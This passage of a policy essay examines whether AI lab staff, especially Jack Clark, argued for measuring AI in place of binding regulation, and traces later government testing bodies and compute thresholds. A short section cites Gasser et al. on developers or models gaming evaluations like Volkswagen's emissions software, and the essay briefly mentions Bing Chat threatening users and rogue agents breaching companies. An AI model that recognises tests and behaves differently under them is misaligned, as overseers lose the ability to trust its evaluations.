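Clark's wider requests would also have brought public money into the field. He asked for more funded PhD places because student demand had outrun supply. At the University of California at Berkeley, applications for AI doctorates grew almost fivefold between 2011 and 2018, from 474 to 2,229, while the number of students admitted grew about three and a half times, from 13 to 46. Clark acknowledged that companies were hiring people away from universities and recruiting students earlier. Taxpayers would therefore have paid to train people whom companies like OpenAI wanted to employ.

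He also wanted public universities to have money to turn research into start-ups. His example was a Berkeley fund that had backed more than 50 companies, which had together raised over $400 million. OpenAI was not asking for a grant, and some of the start-ups might have become its competitors. The benefit to OpenAI was indirect, and any other AI company would have shared it.

Tracking publications and test scores would have drawn more official attention to the companies' results, since a lab that set a record would have appeared in a government report without lobbying for it. Clark thought demonstrations worked even better, though only those with an impressive system could use them this way. He guessed that showing policymakers a live system had a hundred times the impact of a memo polished by a public relations team.

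Finally, measurement offended neither party. Will Hurd, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, told Clark he was in the right place, since the members also discussed how the government buys its computers, which "isn't sexy either". Robin Kelly, the senior Democrat, had opened by quoting a report on the malicious use of AI that OpenAI had co-written. When Hurd asked what problems a government AI competition should address, Clark's suggestions included removing waste from the bureaucracy, improving healthcare for veterans, and predicting environmental damage in places that suffer extreme weather. Few members of Congress would object to any of these. In June 2019, when Democrats controlled the House, Clark also testified to its Science Committee.

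Gary Shapiro's reaction is probably the best evidence of how little Clark's measurement proposal threatened companies. Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, which represented 2,200 American firms, appeared beside Clark in 2018. He argued for "light touch regulation" and complained that Europe's new data protection law would hurt American business, but he also said that he liked the idea of measurement. He seems to have understood it partly as setting national goals, such as halving road deaths.

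Measurement also appealed to people outside industry. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher, said at the same hearing that some companies avoided privacy safeguards because collecting data was part of their business model. When Kelly asked him how Congress could encourage AI companies to adopt stricter safeguards, he praised Clark's points about measurement and suggested starting with how American companies store and secure people's data. Buchanan was criticising the industry at the time, so he is unlikely to have supported measurement as a favour to it.

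### Clark on other policy teams

Clark's 2022 thread contains the strongest evidence against a purely self-interested explanation. He wrote that a surprisingly large part of AI policy work at big technology companies was "follow the birdie", in which companies got governments to look in one direction and away from another area of technical progress, as photographers get children to look at the camera. He described many corporate policy teams as a second line of brand defence behind public relations, reacting more to how things looked than to real problems. He also wrote that some companies kept their policy staff away from their engineers, and that engineers at large firms regularly emailed him to ask for an introduction to their own policy teams.

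He also wrote that some people working on frontier AI policy wanted governments, especially the US government, to have "almost no understanding" of how fast the leading systems were improving, because they thought it safer for companies to handle AI by themselves. Clark disagreed. Neither this passage nor the one about misdirection is in *Spicy takes about AI policy*, the Effective Altruism Forum's selection from the thread, so people who have read only the selection have missed the remarks most relevant to his motives.

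If Clark was right about these people, keeping quiet would have suited AI companies even better than measurement. A company that wanted only to be left alone had no need to publish a graph of its industry's largest training runs, or to send its co-founder to Congress with it. The compute graph drew attention to the kind of work OpenAI was doing, so publishing it would have been a poor way to avoid officials' attention.

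The thread can prove only so much, because Clark named no people or companies and so nobody can check his account. The account also flatters him by comparison. He was criticising large technology companies, and Anthropic was then a small one. He conceded that nearly everyone who works on AI believes they are "one of the good people", and that this is statistically unlikely to be true.

Accurate information can also distract officials. A committee that spends its afternoon on competitions and test scores has less time to ask what a company checks before it releases a model. Nothing in the record suggests that Clark intended this, but it could have happened anyway, and an employer could have welcomed it.

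### Conviction and convenience

Measurement suited OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't establish why their staff argued for it. The staff may have based their views on evidence, and their reasons may have differed from the companies' reasons. Clark could have believed all of his testimony while OpenAI was happy to pay him because his views placed little burden on it. If a company tends to hire policy researchers who don't make burdensome proposals, its managers don't have to tell anyone to drop them.

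Clark wrote in 2022 that companies have the money to build teams that turn up at meetings all the time and slowly change which ideas people consider reasonable, while others struggle to do the same if it isn't their day job. He called this anti-democratic. Clark himself could keep turning up to argue for measurement because AI companies paid his salary.

Clark's continued support for government monitoring of AI is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back at OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2. He had forgotten that OpenAI used the announcement to recommend such monitoring, and wrote that he was still confident in the idea. By then, he was wary of licences for AI developers, new agencies that could delay releases, and a worldwide pause. He thought governments rarely gave back powers once they had them. He also thought people in AI were poor at predicting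 when a danger would arrive and how severe it would be, whereas monitoring would be useful in any future.

These are serious arguments, and they also led to something close to the least burdensome combination of policies Anthropic could have wished for. Measurement suited his employers throughout, so his six years of support for it don't show how far he acted from conviction rather than convenience.

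His views are more informative where they might have hurt his employer. In 2024 he also opposed making it harder and more expensive to deploy large open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's. Licences can protect an established company from newcomers, so his doubts about them did not obviously serve Anthropic either. He argued that restrictions on GPT-2 would have been futile, because the cost of training such a model had fallen from perhaps $100,000 to no more than $500 in five years. But he accepted that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if AI kept improving with scale, as he expected.

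The closest thing to such a test between 2018 and 2022 is the eighth footnote of Whittlestone and Clark's paper. AI companies had the best information about forthcoming systems, but Whittlestone and Clark stopped short of asking for it. One would expect this if Anthropic's interests had shaped the paper. But the two may simply have wanted pilots that a government could start without opposition, and Whittlestone, who shared responsibility for the footnote, did not work for an AI company.

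Earlier drafts could help to settle this. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who had discussed the work or commented on drafts. The company's interests would explain the footnote if Whittlestone and Clark had first asked for internal data and added the footnote after Anthropic's managers objected, but would explain less if it was in the paper from the start. Drafts of the congressional testimony would also be useful, especially if they contained a request for compulsory disclosure that somebody at OpenAI had removed.

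The companies' later conduct is a poorer guide. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and three other executives urged senators in May 2025 to take a hands-off approach to AI. But Lima-Strong described this as a notable shift for some of them, including Altman, so they may not have held this view in 2018. A chief executive's position in 2025 also doesn't show what a policy researcher wanted seven years earlier.

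Comparing the companies' staff with independent experts would probably give the most useful evidence. Buchanan and Whittlestone both favoured measurement, so people could believe in it without being paid by an AI company. What else each group asked for would matter more. If outside experts usually combined measurement with binding rules, and the companies' staff usually asked for measurement alone, the difference would be hard to explain without considering who employed them.

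## Whether measurement took the place of arguing for regulation

A critic could make three independent criticisms of the lab policy researchers: that they spent effort on measurement that should have gone into binding rules, that their calls for evidence gave governments a reason to delay rules, and that they let AI companies control the tests governments would use to judge those companies.

### Effort that could have gone into binding rules

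The case that measurement took effort away from arguing for regulation is strongest if one accepts Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control while it is new. Whittlestone and Clark cited the dilemma to explain why governments should monitor AI, but it also implies that the easiest time to bind AI companies by law was between 2018 and 2022, when few people depended on large language models. Clark spent a large part of his time making graphs, although he was one of the few people who could explain the technology to Congress.

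Measurement displaced work on rules only if somebody would otherwise have done that work. For most of the period there was no general AI bill to support. Clark wrote in his 2022 Twitter thread that Western governments had shown "pretty much zero interest in regulating AI" beyond punishing breaches in a few products. If so, an advocate of binding rules might not have found a sponsor. But Clark thought he had gained influence by turning up for years to talk about measurement, and he could have tried the same method to promote a bill.

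### Regulatory markets

Clark did propose a form of binding regulation. In December 2019, while he was still at OpenAI, he and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and regulation, released the preprint *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They published a revised version in a law journal in 2026. It gives two reasons why governments struggle to regulate AI: officials cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and if they leave technical standards to industry, companies end up making choices about values that elected governments should make.

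The system that Hadfield and Clark propose works as follows:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions or of accidents involving self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
3. It requires the companies it wants to regulate to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. It audits the private regulators and makes rules to keep them honest and competing with each other.

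Suppose a government decides that banks using AI may approve no more than one fraudulent payment in 10,000. A private regulator called Alpha writes detailed rules for its banks. Its competitor, Beta, uses software connected to each bank's systems to check a sample of payments. If Alpha's banks let through three fraudulent payments in 10,000 while Beta's stay within the limit, the government could withdraw Alpha's licence, and Alpha's banks would have to find another regulator. The government would need to count fraudulent payments to make that decision, but it wouldn't need to know how Beta's software works.

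Clark could argue for both measurement and regulation because a government cannot hold a regulator to an outcome that nobody can measure. Banks keep records of fraud, but nobody keeps a similar count of how often a language model helps someone plan a crime.

Regulatory markets would burden companies much more than anything Clark asked of Congress. Companies would have to buy regulation from private regulators, which could penalise them for breaking the rules. A company that chooses and pays its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one, so the model depends heavily on the government's audits. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model won't work in all circumstances.

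Hadfield and Clark's model may also suit AI developers better than a conventional agency would. They point out that in 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry alone, called for a market in AI testing companies. When they introduce the model, they list social media platforms, banks, makers and operators of self-driving cars, and employers as its targets. The list is open-ended, so it could include a company like OpenAI, but most of the companies on it use AI for a particular purpose and do not build general-purpose models.

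In 2020 Brundage and his co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which proposed audits and other ways of checking what developers claim about their systems. An audit is closer to regulation than to measurement only if the company can't refuse it. The proposal therefore shows that OpenAI's staff wanted outsiders to check developers' claims, but not necessarily that they wanted the checks to be compulsory.

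Clark seems to have kept his work on regulation separate from his work on measurement. Whittlestone and Clark did not cite the regulatory markets preprint or *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in 2021, although both were relevant to their argument. In his Senate testimony of September 2022, Clark asked for money for NIST but referred to regulation only vaguely. He did not mention that he had proposed making companies buy regulation almost three years earlier.

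Clark also saw little chance that anybody would build the organisations such proposals needed. In his thread, he wrote that it was hard for a government to set up independent AI auditors because somebody had to arrange the funding. He wrote that a private auditor would need a chief executive with vision, and that most people who could do the job either did not want to do it full-time or felt their time was better spent at AI companies. If he was right, the companies drew effort away from regulation by hiring people who might have become auditors, and this would have happened even if nobody at OpenAI had measured AI progress.

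### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

OpenAI took a position on a binding law before 2023, and it wanted the law to require less of OpenAI. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME on documents the European Commission released under freedom of information rules.

Three OpenAI employees first met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An anonymous source at the Commission said that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

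In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with more specific requests:

- The Act should not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although people could use it for high-risk purposes.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's rules on labelling AI content were enough.
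- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to choose from.

Some of these requests were reasonable. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its system should not have to wait months for permission to fix it. But OpenAI's request to leave general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category would have spared the company most of the Act's heaviest duties, which included transparency, traceability and human oversight. It would also have spared OpenAI's models the assessments for which Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to set clear standards a year earlier.

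The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted. TIME published the September paper in full, and OpenAI confirmed that it had commented on the draft Act, saying that European policymakers had asked it to. The documents are much weaker evidence that the lobbying worked. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI opposed and no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the Act's strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, so nobody can tell how much difference OpenAI made. Parliament also added some duties for developers of powerful general models, including risk assessments.

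Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". He and Chander criticised OpenAI's conduct in 2022, so their criticism applies directly to the period before 2023. It is less clear which people it applies to, because Perrigo does not name the employees who went to Brussels or wrote the paper. Clark had left for Anthropic by then, and the documents concern only OpenAI.

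In his writing, Clark supported measurement alongside a proposal for compulsory regulation, but in front of Congress, measurement came close to replacing that proposal. OpenAI, by contrast, supported measurement while opposing particular rules, at least by 2022. This weakens the idea that measurement displaced advocacy of binding rules at OpenAI, because if its policy staff had spent less time on measurement that year, the company might well have asked them to spend more time lobbying for lighter rules.

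### Calls for evidence as a cause of delay

A government that wants to understand AI before it regulates may never feel ready. In his thread, Clark wrote that AI was progressing at "like 1000X" the rate at which governments were building capacity, and called this "genuine nightmare fuel". He was exaggerating for effect, but if AI improves even twice as fast as officials learn about it, they will know a smaller share of what there is to know about the leading systems each year, and will have a better excuse for waiting.

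In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the general case against waiting to regulate AI. They want governments to use evidence, but object to demands for a high standard of proof before any rule can pass. They compare these demands to the campaigns against regulating tobacco and fossil fuels, and quote S. J. Green, who was head of research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign to delay action on smoking. Green later split with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

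Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to make openly hateful statements, but much harder to find and remove the subtler associations it makes with different groups of people. A good safety record may also be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

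Casper and colleagues criticise participants in the 2024 and 2025 debate over AI regulation. These include Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill, and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted governments to understand the added risks of AI before creating new rules. The criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic before 2023 only if their staff also used a lack of evidence as a reason to delay regulation.

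Measurement mostly did not take the place of arguing for regulation. OpenAI used its compute graph to argue that rapid progress was plausible and that people should start preparing for it, unlike tobacco companies, which cast doubt on a danger. Whittlestone and Clark expected better information to make regulation quicker. But in 2018 Clark advised Congress to measure first and regulate afterwards, and he did not suggest how Congress would know when it had measured enough. His plan could therefore have delayed regulation for years, even though he did not ask for a delay.

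Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information.

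They list 15 goals for rules and institutions that would produce evidence. Several look like compulsory versions of what the lab researchers had wanted.

| What Clark, or Whittlestone and Clark, wanted | The closest goal in Casper and colleagues' list |
| --- | --- |
| A government agency that measures AI | A government institute that researches risks and evaluates systems |
| Estimates of who is using large amounts of compute | A duty on leading developers to document how much compute they use, who provides it and where it is |
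| Government tests of products on sale, with the access of an ordinary customer | A duty on leading developers to have an independent body assess the risks of their systems and report on them |
| A national record of harm caused by AI | A duty on leading developers to report serious incidents promptly |

The two sides largely agree on what governments need to know but disagree about whether companies should have to tell them. Casper and colleagues even cite Hadfield and Clark's work on regulatory markets when they argue that the right rules could make developers compete to be safer.

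Compulsory disclosure, unlike public data, might also lead a company to take more care even if no official reads its reports. At present, a company has a reason not to write down the dangers of its products, because a lawyer could use the document against it in court. If the law requires developers to document their risks and precautions, and lets a court compare one developer's precautions with another's, a careless company is more likely to lose a lawsuit.

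Casper and colleagues also defend rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute. If a government requires developers to register large systems but sets the threshold badly, some companies will have to fill in unnecessary forms, which is a minor harm. Governments could have adopted such a rule without a better science of testing, so the best evidence for the charge of delay is that OpenAI published its compute graph without proposing one. However, proposing no rule is not the same as asking for more time.

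Governments also seem to have preferred the least demanding option. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully met only one of the 15 goals. Both had created an AI institute, which does not in itself place any duty on developers. The EU had met nine of the goals.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, interpret Senate subcommittee testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an example of the argument for delaying regulation. Amodei said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and much less developed than the testing of aeroplanes and cars, so it was important to fund measurement. The passage they quote does not ask for a delay, and Amodei said he wanted the funding so that a system of tests and audits would actually work. But a senator already reluctant to regulate could easily have taken his testimony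 as a reason to wait.

### Who designs the tests

Abdu and Jacobs are mainly concerned about who writes the tests. They follow NIST in defining a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process that experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. Most industries agree on a standard and then test products against it, but AI companies and researchers often write a test before anyone has agreed on what a good result would be. A company can choose the tests on which its model does well and publish the scores as proof that the model is safe.

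OpenAI has described itself as a leader in safety and has pointed to its work on child safety, bias and elections. To test how well a model handles election misinformation, someone has to decide what counts as misinformation. People disagree about this for political reasons, and being good at building AI doesn't qualify anyone to settle the question. If the company writes the test, its staff make that decision, and the decision looks like a technical detail.

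The strongest form of the accusation is that the lab policy researchers helped AI companies gain a role in deciding what safety meant. They told governments that a lack of measurement was one of the main problems in AI policy. The people who knew most about measuring the leading systems worked for the companies that built them, so governments that accepted the argument had good reason to give those companies that role.

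But Abdu and Jacobs are describing company practice several years later. Between 2018 and 2022, Clark's main proposal was for a public body such as NIST to do the measuring. He and Whittlestone had also warned against letting industry write the standards. In a footnote, they wrote that governments would not usually carry out the assessments in the EU's proposed law, but should play a key role in deciding what the assessments involved, so that private interests did not take over. Abdu and Jacobs similarly want governments to make sure that people agree on standards before anyone writes the evaluations, and that somebody represents the public in those discussions.

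Clark's later career fits the accusation better. Although he had predicted in 2021 that companies would fund measurement to suit themselves, he helped Anthropic build its measurement teams. In issue 446 of Import AI, he wrote that he had spent his professional life in AI writing about measurement and building teams to do it, including Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its teams for societal impacts and economic research.

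Anthropic had good reasons to test its own models. A team inside the company can test a model before its release, which a government tester with a customer account cannot. It would also have been strange to leave the models unexamined until governments were ready to test them. But the company controls the team's budget and can decide what the team publishes. Outsiders cannot know which tests the researchers didn't run, however honest the researchers are.

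Government control of the tests would not solve everything either, because developers adapt to whatever they expect a regulator to measure. Gasser et al. compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American officials learned that the carmaker had installed software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, even though the test was official and the law was binding.

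An AI developer could do the same thing deliberately. Gasser et al. also think a model could learn to do it without being told to, since developers train models to score well and feed the scores back into the training. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident, in which case a model may score well without having the ability being tested. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

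This criticism is of current systems and applies only partly to the 2021 proposal. Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition, where the more likely problem was a supplier tuning its product to the test. But the criticism does make their idea of ranking systems in public look worse. Gasser et al. warn that a single score hides trade-offs, because a model can become safer while becoming less transparent. They want several measures that constrain each other, evaluators with different incentives, and each test to expire unless someone shows that it still works.

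All of this would require governments to build more testing capacity than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. Gasser et al. also cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated but monitoring of systems already in use was underdeveloped. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do both.

### Rules that nobody can enforce

The best defence of the researchers who worked on measurement is that a binding rule is of little use if nobody can tell who has broken it. Clark made this point in 2022 when he complained that, on fairness, "regulations are being written where no technology today exists" to enforce them.

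He was right that a fairness law would be difficult to enforce, but better technology would only solve part of the problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A system that selects exactly the qualified people is fair if fairness means equal error rates for both groups, but not if it means equal selection rates. If a law requires only that systems be "fair", an inspector can't decide whether this one complies, even with perfect measurements. Legislators have to choose a definition, which is a political decision.

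Clark's complaint also applies less to process rules, because a government needs no new technology to receive a registration form or an incident report. It would need some way to monitor compute to catch a company that trained a large model without registering it, so measurement still matters for enforcement. But the government can pass the rule first and improve the monitoring later.

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, made a fuller case for measurement in 2026, and one of his examples was methane. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of it until infrared imaging from space made the leaks visible. Satellite images can now link a leak to a particular operator, and operators repair major leaks within days of detection. The EU has adopted requirements for fossil fuel imports that satellites can help verify.

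In Import AI, Clark agreed with the general thesis of Steinhardt's essay. He wrote that measurement makes some property of a system visible to others, who can then work out how to "wire that measurement into governance". Both have a stake in this view, since Steinhardt works for an organisation that builds tools for measuring AI and Clark has built measurement teams. But the methane example shows that measurement can make a rule possible.

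A satellite can take measurements without the operator's permission, though the EU still had to pass a law before importers faced any requirement. An AI company, by contrast, can train and test a model inside a data centre where outsiders can't see it. Steinhardt proposes developing tools for confidential audits, such as secure computing environments where an auditor can examine a model without being able to copy it. Import AI lists privacy-preserving audits among the technologies still needed, and says they would make it less painful for companies to comply with policy.

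Such audits could reveal the internal information that Whittlestone and Clark said in 2021 they were not asking companies to share. They would also weaken a company's main excuse for keeping auditors out, the need to protect its trade secrets. But a company could still refuse unless a law gave auditors a right of access.

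## What governments built afterwards, and how much measurement explains

Britain, the United States and the European Union now all have public bodies that examine advanced AI models. By December 2026, Britain had the best-funded testing institute but no law to back it, while the EU had agreed its law first and then hired people to enforce it. This did not match the last steps of the theory of change, in which governments that learn more about AI build up expertise, and those with the most expertise act first.

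### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has technical experts on the public payroll and is probably the closest thing to the team Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

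The institute has more access to models than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for, which was only what an ordinary customer gets. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October 2026 its scientists were testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

The institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act if the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does.

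The institute's access also depends on the American government. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure. The following month Britain announced that it would be able to test the latest models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain now makes its own measurements instead of depending on outsiders for them, which Whittlestone and Clark had warned governments against, but it still needs outsiders to provide the models.

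### The American centre

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside NIST, where Clark had wanted the government to measure AI. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* attributes the wording to Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

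CAISSI can't compel companies to cooperate either. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a framework for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. CAISSI has a role in these pre-release tests.

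In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Clark had asked the Senate for this kind of monitoring three years earlier. But the centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published in El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his successor resigned after three months.

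CAISI is also moving somewhat closer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House might change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the move could bring the centre more money. A House committee had voted in June for a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

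NIST still does the kind of work Clark wanted. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme announced in July that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. But although Clark and his colleagues concentrated on Washington for years, the body they helped to argue for there is much weaker than the one in London.

The American government used other powers when it acted against particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and lifted it by the end of the month. According to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, CAISSI, under its previous name, was not central to the episode. Clark had told Congress in 2018 that export controls did not really apply to AI.

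### The European Commission

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

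These powers mostly concern models already on the European market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which may be months before its launch. The Commission can therefore know that a powerful model is coming without having a clear right to test it.

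In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had written for it. The code describes how developers of the most capable models can assess risks and report on them to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Whittlestone and Clark had complained in 2021 that nobody had agreed on what an assessment should involve. The code partly fixes that, although the companies still do most of the assessing.

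The EU had a monitoring programme before the Act. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of gaps in British monitoring, describes AI Watch, a Commission project that tracks AI research, investment and use in Europe. AI Watch's researchers found that test scores alone were not a suitable way for policymakers to assess what AI could do. But the Commission set up the AI Office only in early 2024, after negotiators had agreed the Act. So in the EU, the decision to regulate AI led the government to build expertise, rather than the reverse.

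### How compute entered the law

The compute threshold is the clearest case of a measurement becoming part of a law. OpenAI published its compute graph in 2018 without proposing a threshold. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above a certain amount of compute, and the EU adopted a lower threshold the following year.

| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | In petaflop/s-days | Compared with GPT-3 | Main consequence |
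| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, most models | 10²⁶ operations | About 1.16 million | About 320 times as much | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
| US executive order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ operations | About 1,160 | About a third as much | The same |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | About 116,000 | About 32 times as much | The law presumes a "systemic risk", so the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |

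The executive order also made companies report computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. At a third of its top speed, the share OpenAI had assumed for AlexNet, it would need about 35 days. Officials could therefore learn about a cluster before anyone used it for a reportable training run.

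Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The American threshold ended because of that decision, not because the threshold had failed as a measurement. A president can cancel an order alone, whereas the EU would have to amend its law.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, a trend Hernandez and Brown had begun to measure in 2020. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, after about two years at the slower rate or seven months at the faster one. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold and to designate models below it, which requires continued measurement.

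### Where the drafters got the idea

Neither the executive order nor the Act gives a source for its number. Both numbers are counts of the operations used to train a single model, the quantity OpenAI plotted in its 2018 graph. The match may reflect OpenAI's influence, but many other researchers were using the same quantity by 2023.

A better link is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including Whittlestone, Brundage and other staff from OpenAI. An appendix gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple threshold for identifying models that might be dangerous, and Biden's order used the same number less than four months later. The order's drafters may have taken the number from the paper, or they may have chosen it themselves because it was a round number just above the estimated compute used to train the largest models of the time.

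A more detailed paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), appeared in February 2024, too late to have influenced either decision. It argued that compute suits regulation because officials can detect large data centres, deny people access to chips and count operations, and because few companies make the chips. Five of its 19 authors, including Sastry and Brundage, worked at OpenAI, and the paper cited the 2018 compute study.

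The paper shows how far lab researchers had moved since Clark's testimony. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring developers and cloud companies to report training compute, and even physically limiting how chips connect to each other. They present these as illustrations and disagree about which are desirable. But training compute, a measurement OpenAI had once used to ask for university funding, was now part of a serious discussion of compulsory controls.

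The compute researchers probably influenced the form of the thresholds, though no drafter says so in any public document. They gave drafters a quantity that someone could calculate before a model was finished, when nobody could yet test its capabilities.

### Two proposals from 2023

In April 2023 Anthropic proposed that Congress give NIST considerably more money for AI measurement and standards. It argued that governments would need to measure AI systems to regulate them effectively, and that NIST already had the right experience. The proposal was close to Clark's first request in 2018 and still placed no duty on Anthropic. It came five months after ChatGPT's release, when many politicians were willing to consider much more than this.

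The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published its study that July. It took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark, and repeated their comparison with inflation figures. But it also thought the government could make developers report their training compute and information about their data. It suggested that cloud companies could require documentation from customers who wanted to train models. For riskier systems, it raised the possibility of a legal duty to disclose information if companies would not share it voluntarily.

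The main reason for these suggestions was that existing monitoring relied on what companies chose to publish. Epoch AI had data on more than 500 models but would miss any that developers kept secret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, depended on news stories and volunteers. OpenAI had just declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data, partly because of competition. A government that followed the 2021 paper's advice to rely on what a customer could see would have had the same gap.

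The study also recommended that the government start small pilots immediately, including one in which leading companies would tell officials when they began large training runs. Learning of a run at its start is more useful than counting compute afterwards, because officials would have time to prepare their tests.

One weakness of the study is its claim that OpenAI researchers had found a direct relationship between a model's compute and its potential effects on society. The scaling-law research it cites did not measure effects on society.

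The study offers some evidence on whether lab researchers asked for so little because of who employed them. The outside group that wrote it accepted much of the 2021 argument and also proposed compulsory disclosure, which the companies' staff had mostly avoided. But this is a single case, and the group was writing two years later, after ChatGPT and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 had changed the debate.

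### ChatGPT and the timing of decisions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Britain had created a taskforce and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Lab researchers had published graphs and briefed officials for more than four years without prompting government action on this scale. Politicians who would never have read about measurements of training compute could type a question into ChatGPT and see what AI could do.

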